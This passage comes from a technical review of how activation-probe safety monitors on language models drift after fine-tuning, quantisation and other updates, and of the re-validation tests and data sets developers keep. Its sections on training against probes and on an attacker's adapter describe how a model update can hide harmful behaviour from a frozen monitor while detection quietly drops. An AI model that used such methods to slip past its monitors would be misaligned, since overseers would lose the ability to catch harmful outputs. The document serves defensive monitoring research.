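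Which tokens a probe reads also matters. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt. These probes failed open after the Llama update, where the earlier probes had failed closed, and after the Qwen update, where the earlier probes had shown no failure. They did not fail after the OLMo-2 step from base model to SFT, where the earlier probes had. Shire and Kim also selected new layers and settings for the repeat, so the tokens may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the results make it hard to support a claim that an update breaks monitors without specifying which monitor.

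A stable overall rate can also hide a rise in false positives on particular kinds of prompts. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by only 17%, but the same monitor flagged XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often as before. People who ask innocent questions about medication or computer security would notice the change long before it showed up in the average.

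Two further checks make an artefact less likely. Running identical Mistral weights on a different type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase comparisons, so the problem is not limited to linear probes.

### Safety data and general data

Public releases change many things at once, so to vary only the training data, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA for 25, 100 and 400 steps on Alpaca's general instructions and on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. They measured how far the false-positive rate ended up from its 1% target at each layer and averaged these distances over layers on a logarithmic scale.

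After 25 steps, the rate was off target by a typical factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca, 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 with HH-harmless. After 100 steps, the factors were about 1.4, 4.6 and 6.7. Safety data also did far more damage than general data after 400 steps. The HH-harmless result deserves less weight because some of its training conversations contained prompts that Shire and Kim later used for testing. However, the result held after the matches they had registered were removed. PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact overlap with the test prompts.

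In Shire and Kim's experiments, damage was greatest after 25 training steps for all three datasets, contrary to their prediction that it would grow with the length of training. The average benign activation had also moved furthest at that point. They ran each combination only once, so a second run might look different, but the result is a reason to test even short fine-tunes.

They think safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. Duan's harmfulness probes fit this pattern, since they degraded most under safety-style fine-tunes and little under the fine-tune for personal data. The refusal probes do not fit it because they stayed stable, so what a developer trains is still not a reliable guide to which monitor will break.

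### Explaining the change with a mean and a spread

Most of the change in the false-positive rate follows from how the benign scores shift and stretch. Shire and Kim tested this with what they call a two-moment model. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model replaces each old score s with

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

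and counts how many of the adjusted scores reach the old threshold.

Suppose the benign scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with T at 2.33, and the update changed the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. A prompt now reaches T if its old score was at least (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2, or about 1.53. If the scores are normally distributed, 6.4% of benign prompts now reach T, up from 1%. The shift in the mean alone would have raised this to 3.4%. With real data, the calculation uses the actual old scores, so they don't need to be normally distributed.

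Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its evaluation scores. The model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed only a shift.

Many of those 63 had barely changed, so they were easy to match. In the 22 where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close enough in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. The model takes its mean and spread from the same updated scores it is used to explain, so it can account for a change after the fact but can't forecast one. The fit still suggests that in most of these cases the whole distribution of benign scores moved or widened, and that a small group of odd prompts wasn't responsible.

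This agrees with the small AUROC changes. When Shire and Kim trained fresh probes on the updated models, AUROC typically changed by about 0.002, so the old probes had lost almost no ability to separate the two classes.

### Stages of post-training, and compression

Three anonymous papers, under review when Shire and Kim described them, extend the measurements to newer models. *The Base Case* (2026) takes probes from one training stage of OLMo-3-7B or Apertus-8B and reuses them at another stage of the same model, with thresholds set to flag 5% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim report that the probes' rankings held but their false-positive rate drifted, and that it changed less after updates to a model that had already been through post-training than after updates to the base model.

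*Fighting the Drift* (2026) follows OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It compares frozen probes with probes refitted at each stage, and most of the gap between them is already present after the supervised stage. The second-phase table above shows the same pattern for OLMo-2, whose false-positive rate rose almost sixfold at the supervised step and then changed by about 5% at each later step. However, OLMo-2's supervised step also introduced the chat format.

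These results suggest that a large shift is most likely during the first round of post-training. They are less relevant to a company that fits its monitors to a finished chat model, because those monitors are fitted after that step. Later releases can still degrade monitors, as happened between the two Mistral-7B-Instruct versions.

In *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression* (2026), Shire and Kim test 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero, among other methods. They report that a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after this pruning, and that a probe keeping its AUROC did not guarantee that the compressed model still refused harmful requests. Pruning differs from quantisation, and Duan's reassuring figures remain the best available evidence on ranking in quantised models. But those figures don't show whether a fixed threshold still works after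 quantisation, which matters because models are routinely compressed to make serving cheaper.

### Updates trained against the probe

The updates discussed so far did not involve the monitor, but a developer can also train the model on a probe's score, rewarding activations that the probe classifies as harmless. Wehner and Fritz (2025) warn in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that, by Goodhart's law, a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target.

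*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that are updated throughout training. Its harmfulness experiments use Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct modified to remove its refusals. At each step, the model writes replies, the probe scores the model's activations on them, and training pushes the scores towards harmless. A penalty keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

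When the probe was frozen during training, its loss fell to zero, which means that it no longer classified the replies as harmful. Yet the replies' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much real help a reply gives to a harmful request. Training had moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. The old monitor would have given this update a perfect score even though the model was still harmful.

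Repeatedly updating the probe during training worked much better. Harmfulness fell substantially, while general ability stayed close to its original level. A similar experiment with Qwen3-14B raised a measure of honesty from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. The safer models rarely refused outright. They often answered a harmless version of the question, and a large share of their replies to harmful prompts was disrupted text.

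To test whether a monitor could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models from the runs with updated probes. These reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.99. New probes could also detect harmfulness in the models that had evaded a frozen probe. The property therefore remained detectable, but a developer who trains against a monitor needs a new one afterwards. These AUROC values come from the best layer and from prompts like those the probes were trained on, so they don't establish how a new monitor would perform at a strict alarm rate.

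Other researchers have deliberately trained models to evade internal monitors, including monitors that the models did not encounter in training.

### Why the studies disagree

Duan mainly measured ranking, while Shire and Kim mainly measured alarm rates, but their AUROC results also differ. Duan's LoRA updates lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037, and Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes lowered it by about 0.009.

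Differences in how the probes were trained may explain some of this. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 examples, whereas Shire and Kim used 3,200 and tested several values to choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. When they switched to the much weaker default penalty, the largest fall in AUROC at any layer in their first-phase updates grew from 0.106 to 0.157. A probe that fits its training data too closely probably depends on details of the activations that an update easily disturbs.

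The studies also used different layers and token positions. Duan pooled six fixed layers, good and bad, while Shire and Kim mainly reported the layer that had worked best on the old model. Duan's probes read a single token at the end of the prompt. When Shire and Kim tried that, the AUROC of the OLMo-2 probe fell by 0.048 at the supervised step, compared with a rise of 0.003 for their averaged version.

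Other results also conflict. Shire and Kim cite Bakker and Louizos (2026), who fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and found that AUROC on XSTest fell by 5 to 10 percentage points on average across layers. Duan's refusal probes hardly changed on the same prompts and partly the same model family. Shire and Kim also cite Das and Fioretto (2026), who applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version and found lower accuracy at most layers. Shire and Kim's own probe ranked prompts slightly better after the same update. They do not explain the difference, and nobody has varied the model, the property, the training data and the amount of training one at a time.

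This makes the published percentages poor forecasts for a developer. Duan found a big drop in 43% of LoRA cells, but that figure depends on which monitors and layers Duan included. It would be lower without the personal-data monitor, for example. The direction of the result is more dependable, since on both models fine-tuning damaged the ranking far more often than quantisation did.

### From small models to frontier systems

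All the threshold measurements with published details used models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Tsatsos found stable rankings in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is some evidence that AUROC remains stable at a larger scale, but did not set a threshold for a chosen alarm rate. The other data show no trend with size. Duan's two models differ in maker and design as well as size, and most of Shire and Kim's models have seven to nine billion parameters.

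Production monitors also differ from the ones in these experiments. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads many layers at once and passes what it flags to a second classifier, which can filter out some false alarms but uses extra computation to check them. Google DeepMind designed its probes for inputs far longer than the prompts in Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix. Either design could make a monitor more or less robust to an update.

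A major new frontier model may also have a different hidden size, in which case the old probe can't be reused. The small-model results are probably most relevant to updates between such releases, such as an extra round of safety training, a customer's adapter or a quantised copy. The old monitor still runs after these updates, so nobody has to replace it.

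## Tests to run after each update

Six tests help show whether a frozen monitor still works after an update. They appear roughly in order of effort, from comparing two configuration files to scoring labelled harmful prompts. Measures of similarity between the two models also need no labels, but they come last because they are the least informative about the monitor.

### Compatibility

The first test lists the differences between the two models' configuration files, tokenisers and chat templates. Shire and Kim compared seven configuration fields: hidden size, number of layers, vocabulary size, maximum input length, the base and scaling of the position encoding, and the sliding window that limits how far back a layer can look. To check the tokeniser and template, a developer can run the stored prompts through both versions and compare the resulting tokens.

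A monitor can't be reused if the hidden size changes, and if the layer count changes, the old layer index may point to a different stage of the computation. Other differences are hard to interpret. Two position settings changed between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral-7B base model, and the monitor's false-positive rate stayed almost exactly the same. The same two settings changed between the Instruct versions, where the monitor lost half its detections. Mistral's update from base to instruct changed none of the seven fields but raised false alarms fifteenfold, so matching settings are not evidence that a monitor works.

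Before blaming the update, a developer should also run the old model through the test code and confirm that the old scores reappear. Shire and Kim did a similar check in their fine-tuning experiments, requiring each untrained adapter to leave the base model's activations unchanged to within 0.0001.

### Counting flags on benign prompts

The second test runs the benign reference set through the new model and counts the prompts that score at or above T. If 10 of 1,000 prompts reached T on the old model and 34 do on the new one, the false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 3.4%. The count requires no new labels and no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

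This test is noisy because so few prompts lie near T. If an update exactly doubled the true rate from 1% to 2%, the count would average 20 with a standard deviation of more than 4, so about half of all reference sets would show less than a doubling.

The false-alarm count also covers only the kinds of prompt in the set. After OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning step, false alarms rose about sixfold on ordinary benign prompts and about tenfold on the XSTest prompts that are safe but sound alarming. Counting false alarms on such prompts separately takes little effort.

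The old model needs the same count, because a monitor can miss its target even without an update. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on one group of cases and applied them to another without changing the model. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7%, or 20.0% when the monitor also used features of the text. With the same 10% limit, the monitor flagged 2.0% on a set of high-stakes prompts and 8.7% on a set for predicting refusals.

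Gao's thresholds include a safety margin, which explains some of the shortfall but makes the overshoot more surprising. If the AgentDojo test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. A developer who measured only the new model could easily blame an update for a mismatch like this.

The false-alarm count also has to use the same unit as the target. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at a task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. If a monitor independently flags each safe attempt 5% of the time, it flags about 40% of cases with ten safe attempts. A monitor that meets its target per prompt can therefore far exceed it per conversation.

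### Estimating the rate from the mean and spread

The third test uses the same benign scores but summarises them by their mean and standard deviation. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be those quantities on the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check treats both sets of scores as normally distributed and compares the shares above T:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

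As before, Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. The result, G, estimates how many times larger the false-positive rate has become. The researchers train five probes on different subsamples and average G over them.

In the earlier example, benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, T is 2.326 and every score rises by 0.5. The share of benign scores above T rises from 1% to 1 − Φ(1.826), or 3.4%, so G is about 3.4. The check flags the monitor because G is above 2.

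Every stored prompt contributes to the mean and spread, so G is less sensitive than the direct count to a few prompts near T. But it can miss a change in a small group. Suppose the scores of 2% of benign prompts, perhaps those about medication, rise by 3 standard deviations and the rest don't change. The true false-positive rate rises to about 2.5%, but the mean rises by only 0.06 and the standard deviation only to 1.08, so G is about 1.8 and the monitor passes. Both tests use the same scores, so a developer has no reason to skip either.

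### Detection in each harm category

The fourth test checks whether the monitor still catches harmful prompts, which benign prompts can't show directly. It runs labelled harmful prompts through the new model and measures the share flagged at T in each harm category.

A change in the monitor's scores on benign inputs is sometimes an indirect sign of failure, as it would have been when the monitor on Mistral-7B-Instruct failed open. But scores on harmful inputs can fall while benign scores stay the same, which could happen when a developer trains the model against a frozen probe.

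Shire and Kim produced a case like this to simulate an attacker who controls the update. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 on general instructions, then added a small adapter trained to lower the monitor's scores on one harm category and leave the rest unchanged. They targeted three categories and did five training runs for each at the stronger setting. In one category, three of the five runs cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the estimated-rate check or a check on AUROC.

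They then tried a canary set of 47 to 99 secret labelled prompts per category. Among the models trained at the stronger setting, it flagged all eight in which the targeted category had lost at least 10 points, including those three. But they designed this test after scoring the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it, so it may be less reliable than this result suggests. It was better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. The fall on the canary prompts was within a factor of 1.5 of the fall on the larger test set in only five of nine cases.

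This test can reveal a drop in detection only in the categories it covers. It can also miss a drop on new styles of attack, because a monitor can detect one set of harmful prompts well and another badly.

### AUROC and the change in each score

Once a developer has scored labelled harmful and benign prompts, computing AUROC takes almost no extra work. Shire and Kim turned Duan's criteria into a rule that flags a monitor if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The rule misses uniform shifts in scores, and it can also pass a monitor that detects very little. For example, one of Gao's AgentDojo monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

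AUROC is more useful for diagnosis, since a new threshold can correct a shift but not a poor ranking.

As another diagnostic, Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's new score against its old one and fitting a straight line. On artificial data, a pure shift gave a line with slope 1 that fitted every point exactly. Weakening the signal to 0.6 of its original strength reduced the slope to 0.69, and the line explained 95% of the variation in the new scores. At 0.3 of the original strength, the slope was 0.45 and the line explained 72%.

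When plotting each prompt's new score against its old one, a developer should look at the scatter as well as the slope, because multiplying every score by 0.7 would lower the slope but leave the prompts in the same order. The plot requires the old scores, so the developer has to store them or keep the old model.

### Similarity between the two models

Similarity measures compare the two models' activations without using the monitor's threshold, T. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the activations for the same set of prompts are arranged relative to one another in each model. It equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a shift, a rotation or a uniform change of scale. An update could therefore shift every activation by the same amount and push many benign scores past T while CKA stays at 1.

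Activation similarity between the old and new models can be a misleading guide to whether a monitor still works. Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and found that CKA, a similarity measure, was at least 0.993 at every layer they measured, yet the monitor's false-positive rate more than tripled. Tsatsos found cosines of only 0.79 to 0.96 between the activations of base models and their distilled successors on the same prompts, but the transferred probes ranked prompts about as well as before.

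Another common measure is the cosine between the old and new directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Because of sampling noise, it falls short of 1 even for an unchanged model. Varshney gives a formula for the average cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class and d is the hidden size. The separation ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate within a class. The formula describes estimates from two halves of the data, each with n/2 prompts per class.

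Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reported a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the refusal directions of the original and quantised Llama-2-7B. Varshney calculates that, with 512 prompts per class, two estimates of the direction from an unchanged model would have a cosine similarity between 0.992 and 0.997, depending on how the separation measured on a smaller model carries over to this one. Chhabra and Khalili did not report how many prompts they used, so readers can't tell whether 0.996 is good evidence that the direction stayed the same after quantisation.

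It is better to compare the cosine between the original and updated models' directions with the noise within the updated model. Varshney used this comparison to conclude that 4-bit quantisation rotates the direction. Within the quantised model, estimates of the direction from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The cosine between the original and quantised models' directions was 0.965, more than two standard deviations lower. The method can't detect a drop smaller than about 0.01, so Varshney does not claim that 8-bit quantisation preserved the direction.

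*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives an almost linear relation between AUROC and a cosine that accounts for how activations vary in each direction. This cosine could help predict how well a probe ranks prompts, but like AUROC, it would not detect a change in the alarm rate.

### How well the checks find damage

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 cells, each pairing one first-phase comparison with one layer. They counted a cell as damaged if the monitor failed open or closed on benign prompts that the label-free checks had not used. On average, about 103 cells were damaged and 53 were not.

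| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 cells. It never raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the damage.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the old and new benign scores come from different distributions. It detected the most damage but also flagged nearly half the undamaged cells, because it responds to shifts too small to matter. With 1,000 normally distributed scores from each model and the usual 5% significance level, the test flags gaps of about 6 percentage points or more between the two cumulative distributions. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations creates a gap of 8 points, so the test would typically flag it, even though the shift raises a 1% false-positive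 rate to only 1.7%, which is less than double.

Direct counting and the estimated rate performed about equally well. Both made errors, partly because the stored prompts and the test prompts are different samples, so a monitor near the factor-of-two line can fall on one side of it with the stored prompts and on the other with the test prompts. After Qwen2.5's instruction tuning, the estimated-rate check caught only one of about three damaged layers on average. After the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers.

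These percentages have no confidence intervals, and layers of the same model are not independent tests. The estimated-rate check did even better on the Mistral fine-tunes, flagging 96% of damaged cells and clearing 99% of undamaged ones. But when Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores by fixed amounts, the check cleared only 57% of undamaged cells. The evidence supports using it as an early warning and settling close cases with a direct count on more prompts.

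### Choosing which monitors to test first

A developer with many monitors may not have time to test them all at once. Duan trained statistical models to predict how much AUROC each monitor would lose, using only information available before testing the updated model. The inputs include the type of update, the monitor, the layer and the monitor's earlier test results. They also include measurements of the old activations, such as the distance between the average harmful and average benign activations.

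Duan compared the predictor with eight lookup tables, which predict the average loss seen in similar cases, such as the same update at the same layer. Both methods were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the real order. To count as a success, the predictor had to beat the best lookup table by at least 0.05 in two of four tests, each of which left something out of the training data.

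| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The predictor met the target in three tests but failed on an unseen model. The study included only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well it could do with more training data. Still, a developer adopting a new model would also be applying the predictor to an unseen model, which is where there is least reason to trust it.

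Even a modest gain in ranking can save work. If a developer could re-test only 30% of the cells, Duan's predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives. But much of its information comes from simple labels such as the monitor, update and layer. With these alone, it reached a correlation of 0.669 in a separate comparison, and adding all the other inputs raised this only to 0.703.

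The predictor can't show that a monitor works. With a correlation of about 0.7, a monitor near the bottom of the list could still fail. The predictor's inputs describe the type of update but include no measurements of the new model, so it would give the same forecast for a clean adapter and a sabotaged one of the same type. It also forecasts changes in AUROC, not alarm rates. None of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons had a big drop in AUROC, so even a perfect forecast of big drops would have missed all 11 failures at the threshold. Duan recommends using the predictor to set priorities and warns that it must not replace re-measurement.

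### Pass and fail rules

The following rules use cut-offs from the studies where these exist.

| Test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Fail if the hidden size or layer count differs. After any other difference, run all the remaining tests. |
| Direct count | Fail if the false-positive rate is at least twice, or at most half, the old model's rate on the same prompts. |
| Estimated rate | Fail if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. |
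| Detection by category | Fail if the share flagged falls by at least 10 percentage points in any category. |
| AUROC | Fail if it falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. |
| Similarity | No value counts as a pass. A low value is a reason to investigate. |

A monitor that fails on the direct count or on detection should be treated as failed even if its AUROC is good. If the direct count and the estimated rate disagree, it is safer to treat the monitor as failed until a count on more benign prompts resolves the disagreement.

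The factor-of-two rule comes from research and may be too loose for a particular service. A monitor that goes from 10,000 to 19,000 false alarms a day would pass, even if the company had enough reviewers for only 12,000. Small increases can also add up. Three updates that each raise the rate by a factor of 1.5 would all pass, but together they would more than triple it. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the one on which they approved the monitor, as well as with the previous one.

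The rules also need a third outcome, besides pass and fail, for tests with too little data. Gao's method requires at least 59 independent safe cases to set a 5% threshold with 95% confidence, and one of the four settings had only 23. The procedure set no threshold for that setting, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting zero false-positive rate as a success.

A developer should fix all these rules before seeing any results, because the choice of rule can decide the outcome. In Shire and Kim's study, 11 monitors failed at a 1% target, but five of them would have passed at 5%. Someone under pressure to release a model could find a reason to prefer the 5% target, or choose a different layer or set of prompts. The developer should therefore record the monitor, the prompts, the target rate, the cut-offs, the minimum amount of data and what happens if the monitor fails.

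The studies differ in how strictly they stuck to criteria set in advance. Shire and Kim, unlike Duan, chose their factor-of-two cut-offs after seeing the first scores, so they present their failure counts as descriptive. Gao required at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt in the AgentDojo test and got 38. Gao reported that the test had too little data rather than lowering the requirement or adding two cases.

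## The labelled data and red-team sets a developer must keep

Every test of a monitor on an updated model starts from stored text, because the developer has to run each prompt through the new model. The old scores came from the old model's activations, so they can't show how the monitor will score the same prompts on the new one. It helps to store the user's message separately from the system text and chat markers, because the new model may use different system text or markers.

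Text is also far smaller than activations. The activations at one layer of a typical open model would take about 8 GB for a single million-token prompt. Shire and Kim did not publish their cached activations and scores, which total 209 GiB, but anyone with the same prompts and models can regenerate them.

Old scores and the old model are still worth keeping for comparison. Shire and Kim have no result on alarming-sounding prompts for OLMo-2's first-phase update because they added that test when the model was no longer in their storage.

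Kramár and colleagues list the data behind Google DeepMind's study of cyberattack probes, which gives an idea of the scale. (A jailbreak is a prompt altered to get past a model's safeguards.)

| Set | Prompts for training | Prompts for validation and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 1,928 | 1,401 |
| Ordinary short benign prompts | 1,206 | 41,415 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 41 | 400 |
| Jailbreaks | – | 21,385 |
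| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | – | 534 |
| Long benign prompts | – | 1,014 |
| Long attacks | – | 2,147 |

By these counts, checking the probes took more than twenty times as many prompts as training them.

### Training data and benign prompts

With the labelled training data, a developer can refit the probe on the new model or choose a new layer. If the monitor reads prompts, the old labels stay valid, because whether a prompt asks for help with an attack doesn't depend on which model reads it. A developer who kept the original prompts and labels can therefore skip collecting labelled prompts again, which Tsatsos lists as part of the work of retraining a probe for each new model.

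Wording that gives the label away can spoil training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, generated about 8,000 synthetic examples to train a probe that detects high-stakes situations. They trained a simple word-count classifier on the examples and discarded the ones it classified most confidently, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by spotting words like "emergency". The finished probe still gave a high-stakes rating to a remark about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit.

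Developers use the benign reference set to count false alarms and to make any later change to the threshold, so it has to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. Kramár and colleagues combined coding and chat traffic from Google products with prompts from Gemini's post-training data. Post-training data are a risky source for re-validation because a later model may have been trained on the same prompts. A reference set also becomes less representative as usage changes. For example, if customers start giving a new model long coding tasks, last year's short chat messages will predict the false alarm rate less accurately.

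Developers need a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, because ordinary traffic contains too few of them to affect the average false-positive rate. For the cyberattack probes, security experts wrote or selected requests such as explaining how a well-known data breach happened or reviewing code for vulnerabilities. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of these requests and 11.5% of benign multi-turn conversations about security.

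Harmful counterparts with similar wording are worth keeping too. After the Phi update, Shire and Kim's monitor flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts, but the share of unsafe counterparts it flagged rose only from 55% to 59%. With the safe prompts alone, a developer couldn't have told whether the monitor had become more sensitive or just worse.

### The canary set

Nobody should train on the harmful prompts in the canary set, and as few people as possible should be able to read them. The set can be small. Shire and Kim used only 99, 71 and 47 canaries in the three categories, and these caught the category-specific losses that other checks missed. The canary check raised no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had set its cut-off high enough to guarantee that result.

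The researchers assumed in this experiment that the canaries were secret, but the prompts came from a public dataset and the selection rule was published, so an attacker could have reconstructed the set. A company needs to write or commission its own canaries. Otherwise, whoever produces the update could train the model so that the monitor still flags the canaries but misses similar prompts.

Repeated use can spoil a canary set even if nobody leaks it. If engineers try ten repairs and keep the one that does best on the canaries, they have fitted the monitor to those prompts, and its score on them will probably be too high. Holding back part of each category until the final check avoids this.

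### Red-team transcripts

A red-team transcript records an attempt to break a model's safeguards, including the system text, every message from the attacker and the model, and whether the monitor flagged anything. The attacker's messages are useful test inputs because a monitor's performance on simple harmful requests is a poor guide to how it handles a determined attacker. The mean-pooled linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' study missed 14% of short attacks, but 63% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of jailbreaks.

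Transcripts of multi-turn attacks go out of date faster than single prompts because the attacker's later messages respond to the model's replies. A new model would have replied differently, so the attacker would have written something else. Replaying the transcript shows whether the monitor still catches the old attack, but it can't replace a new red-team exercise.

Some labels in a red-team set also depend on the old model. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each attack as a story. Rewriting can make a request harmless, so they used an automated grader to confirm that the model's reply was still harmful. A developer who moves such a set to a new model should run that check again.

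### Long inputs and agents

A monitor that works well on short prompts can still miss attacks in long prompts or flag long prompts that are benign. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes caught every long attack and flagged only 1.1% of ordinary short prompts, but it flagged 82% of long benign prompts. A developer who kept long attacks but no long benign examples would have missed these false positives and rated the probe highly.

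Kramár and colleagues built their long examples by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. They put harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, since a monitor may be sensitive to position. The benign examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens each, so running all 1,014 through a new model means processing over 900 million tokens. They were also close to Gemini's maximum input length, so some may no longer fit if a new tokeniser splits the same text into more tokens.

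For agents, which act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, the developer has to keep the whole task, including the tools and their starting state, so that the new model can attempt it from the beginning. A transcript alone isn't enough, because if the new model opens a different file than the old one did, the stored tool results no longer follow from its actions.

### Why replies have to be generated again

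Some monitors read the model's replies as well as the user's prompts. A developer can feed an old reply into the new model and score the resulting activations. Both models process the same text, so this isolates how the new model represents it. But the new model might never write that reply, so the result doesn't show how the monitor will perform in use. To measure that, the developer has to run the stored prompts through the new model and label its replies.

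Suppose the old model gave harmful replies to 120 harmful prompts. The new model gives harmful replies to 40 of them and refuses the other 80. The monitor flags 36 of the 40 harmful replies, or 90%, and none of the refusals. If the developer reuses the labels from the old model's replies, the monitor will seem to catch only 36 of 120, or 30%.

This example also shows that a safer model makes its monitor harder to test. The developer now has 40 harmful replies to measure detection on, down from 120, and may need new prompts or stronger jailbreaks to get more. Generating several replies to each prompt helps less than it seems to, because the replies are likely to be similar.

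There is little direct evidence on how much fresh replies matter, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It trained language models to interpret another model's activations, using either web text or reasoning that the other model had written. Training on the reasoning instead of web text raised the score on a benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs. This is a small gain on a different task, but it suggests that a model's activations on its own text carry information that its activations on web text don't.

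Relabelling introduces errors too. McKenzie and colleagues labelled their test data with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose labels matched human judgements 86.7% of the time. The human annotators agreed with one another only 77.6% of the time, so human labelling would not have removed the problem. The same person or grading model should label the replies of both the old and new models. Otherwise, a change of labeller can look like a change in the monitor.

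### How many prompts are enough

If a monitor flags a true share p of benign prompts, the share it flags in a random sample of n has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true rate of 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.31 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 0.14 for 5,000. If 10 of 1,000 prompts reach the threshold, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 50 of 5,000 do, it runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

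The threshold also has sampling error. Shire and Kim calculate that if a developer sets a threshold to flag 1% of a sample of 1,000 benign prompts, its true flag rate varies with a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. Measuring that rate on another 1,000 prompts adds an error of the same size, for a combined standard deviation of about 0.44 points.

A lower target flag rate requires more data. The relative error in the measured rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of flags, so a monitor that should flag 0.1% of prompts needs 10,000 prompts to reach the relative precision that 1,000 prompts give at 1%.

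Even catching every harmful prompt in a small test set leaves considerable doubt about a monitor's true miss rate. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks in a category has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 in a random sample. Catching all 60 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% requires 299 prompts without a miss. Gao's minimum of 59 safe cases for a 5% threshold follows from the same arithmetic.

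These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but variants of the same request are not. Kramár and colleagues produced their 21,385 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of alterations to prompts from their set of short attacks, which had 1,401 prompts for validation and testing. If a monitor tends to catch or miss all versions of a request, the set is closer to 1,400 independent tests than to 21,000.

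Testing each harm category separately requires more labelled data and makes a false warning more likely. Twenty categories with 100 prompts each require 2,000 labelled harmful prompts. If each category's test has a 5% chance of a false warning, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false warning is 64%. Shire and Kim avoided this by setting a single cut-off for the largest fall among their three categories.

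### Scoring the same prompts before and after

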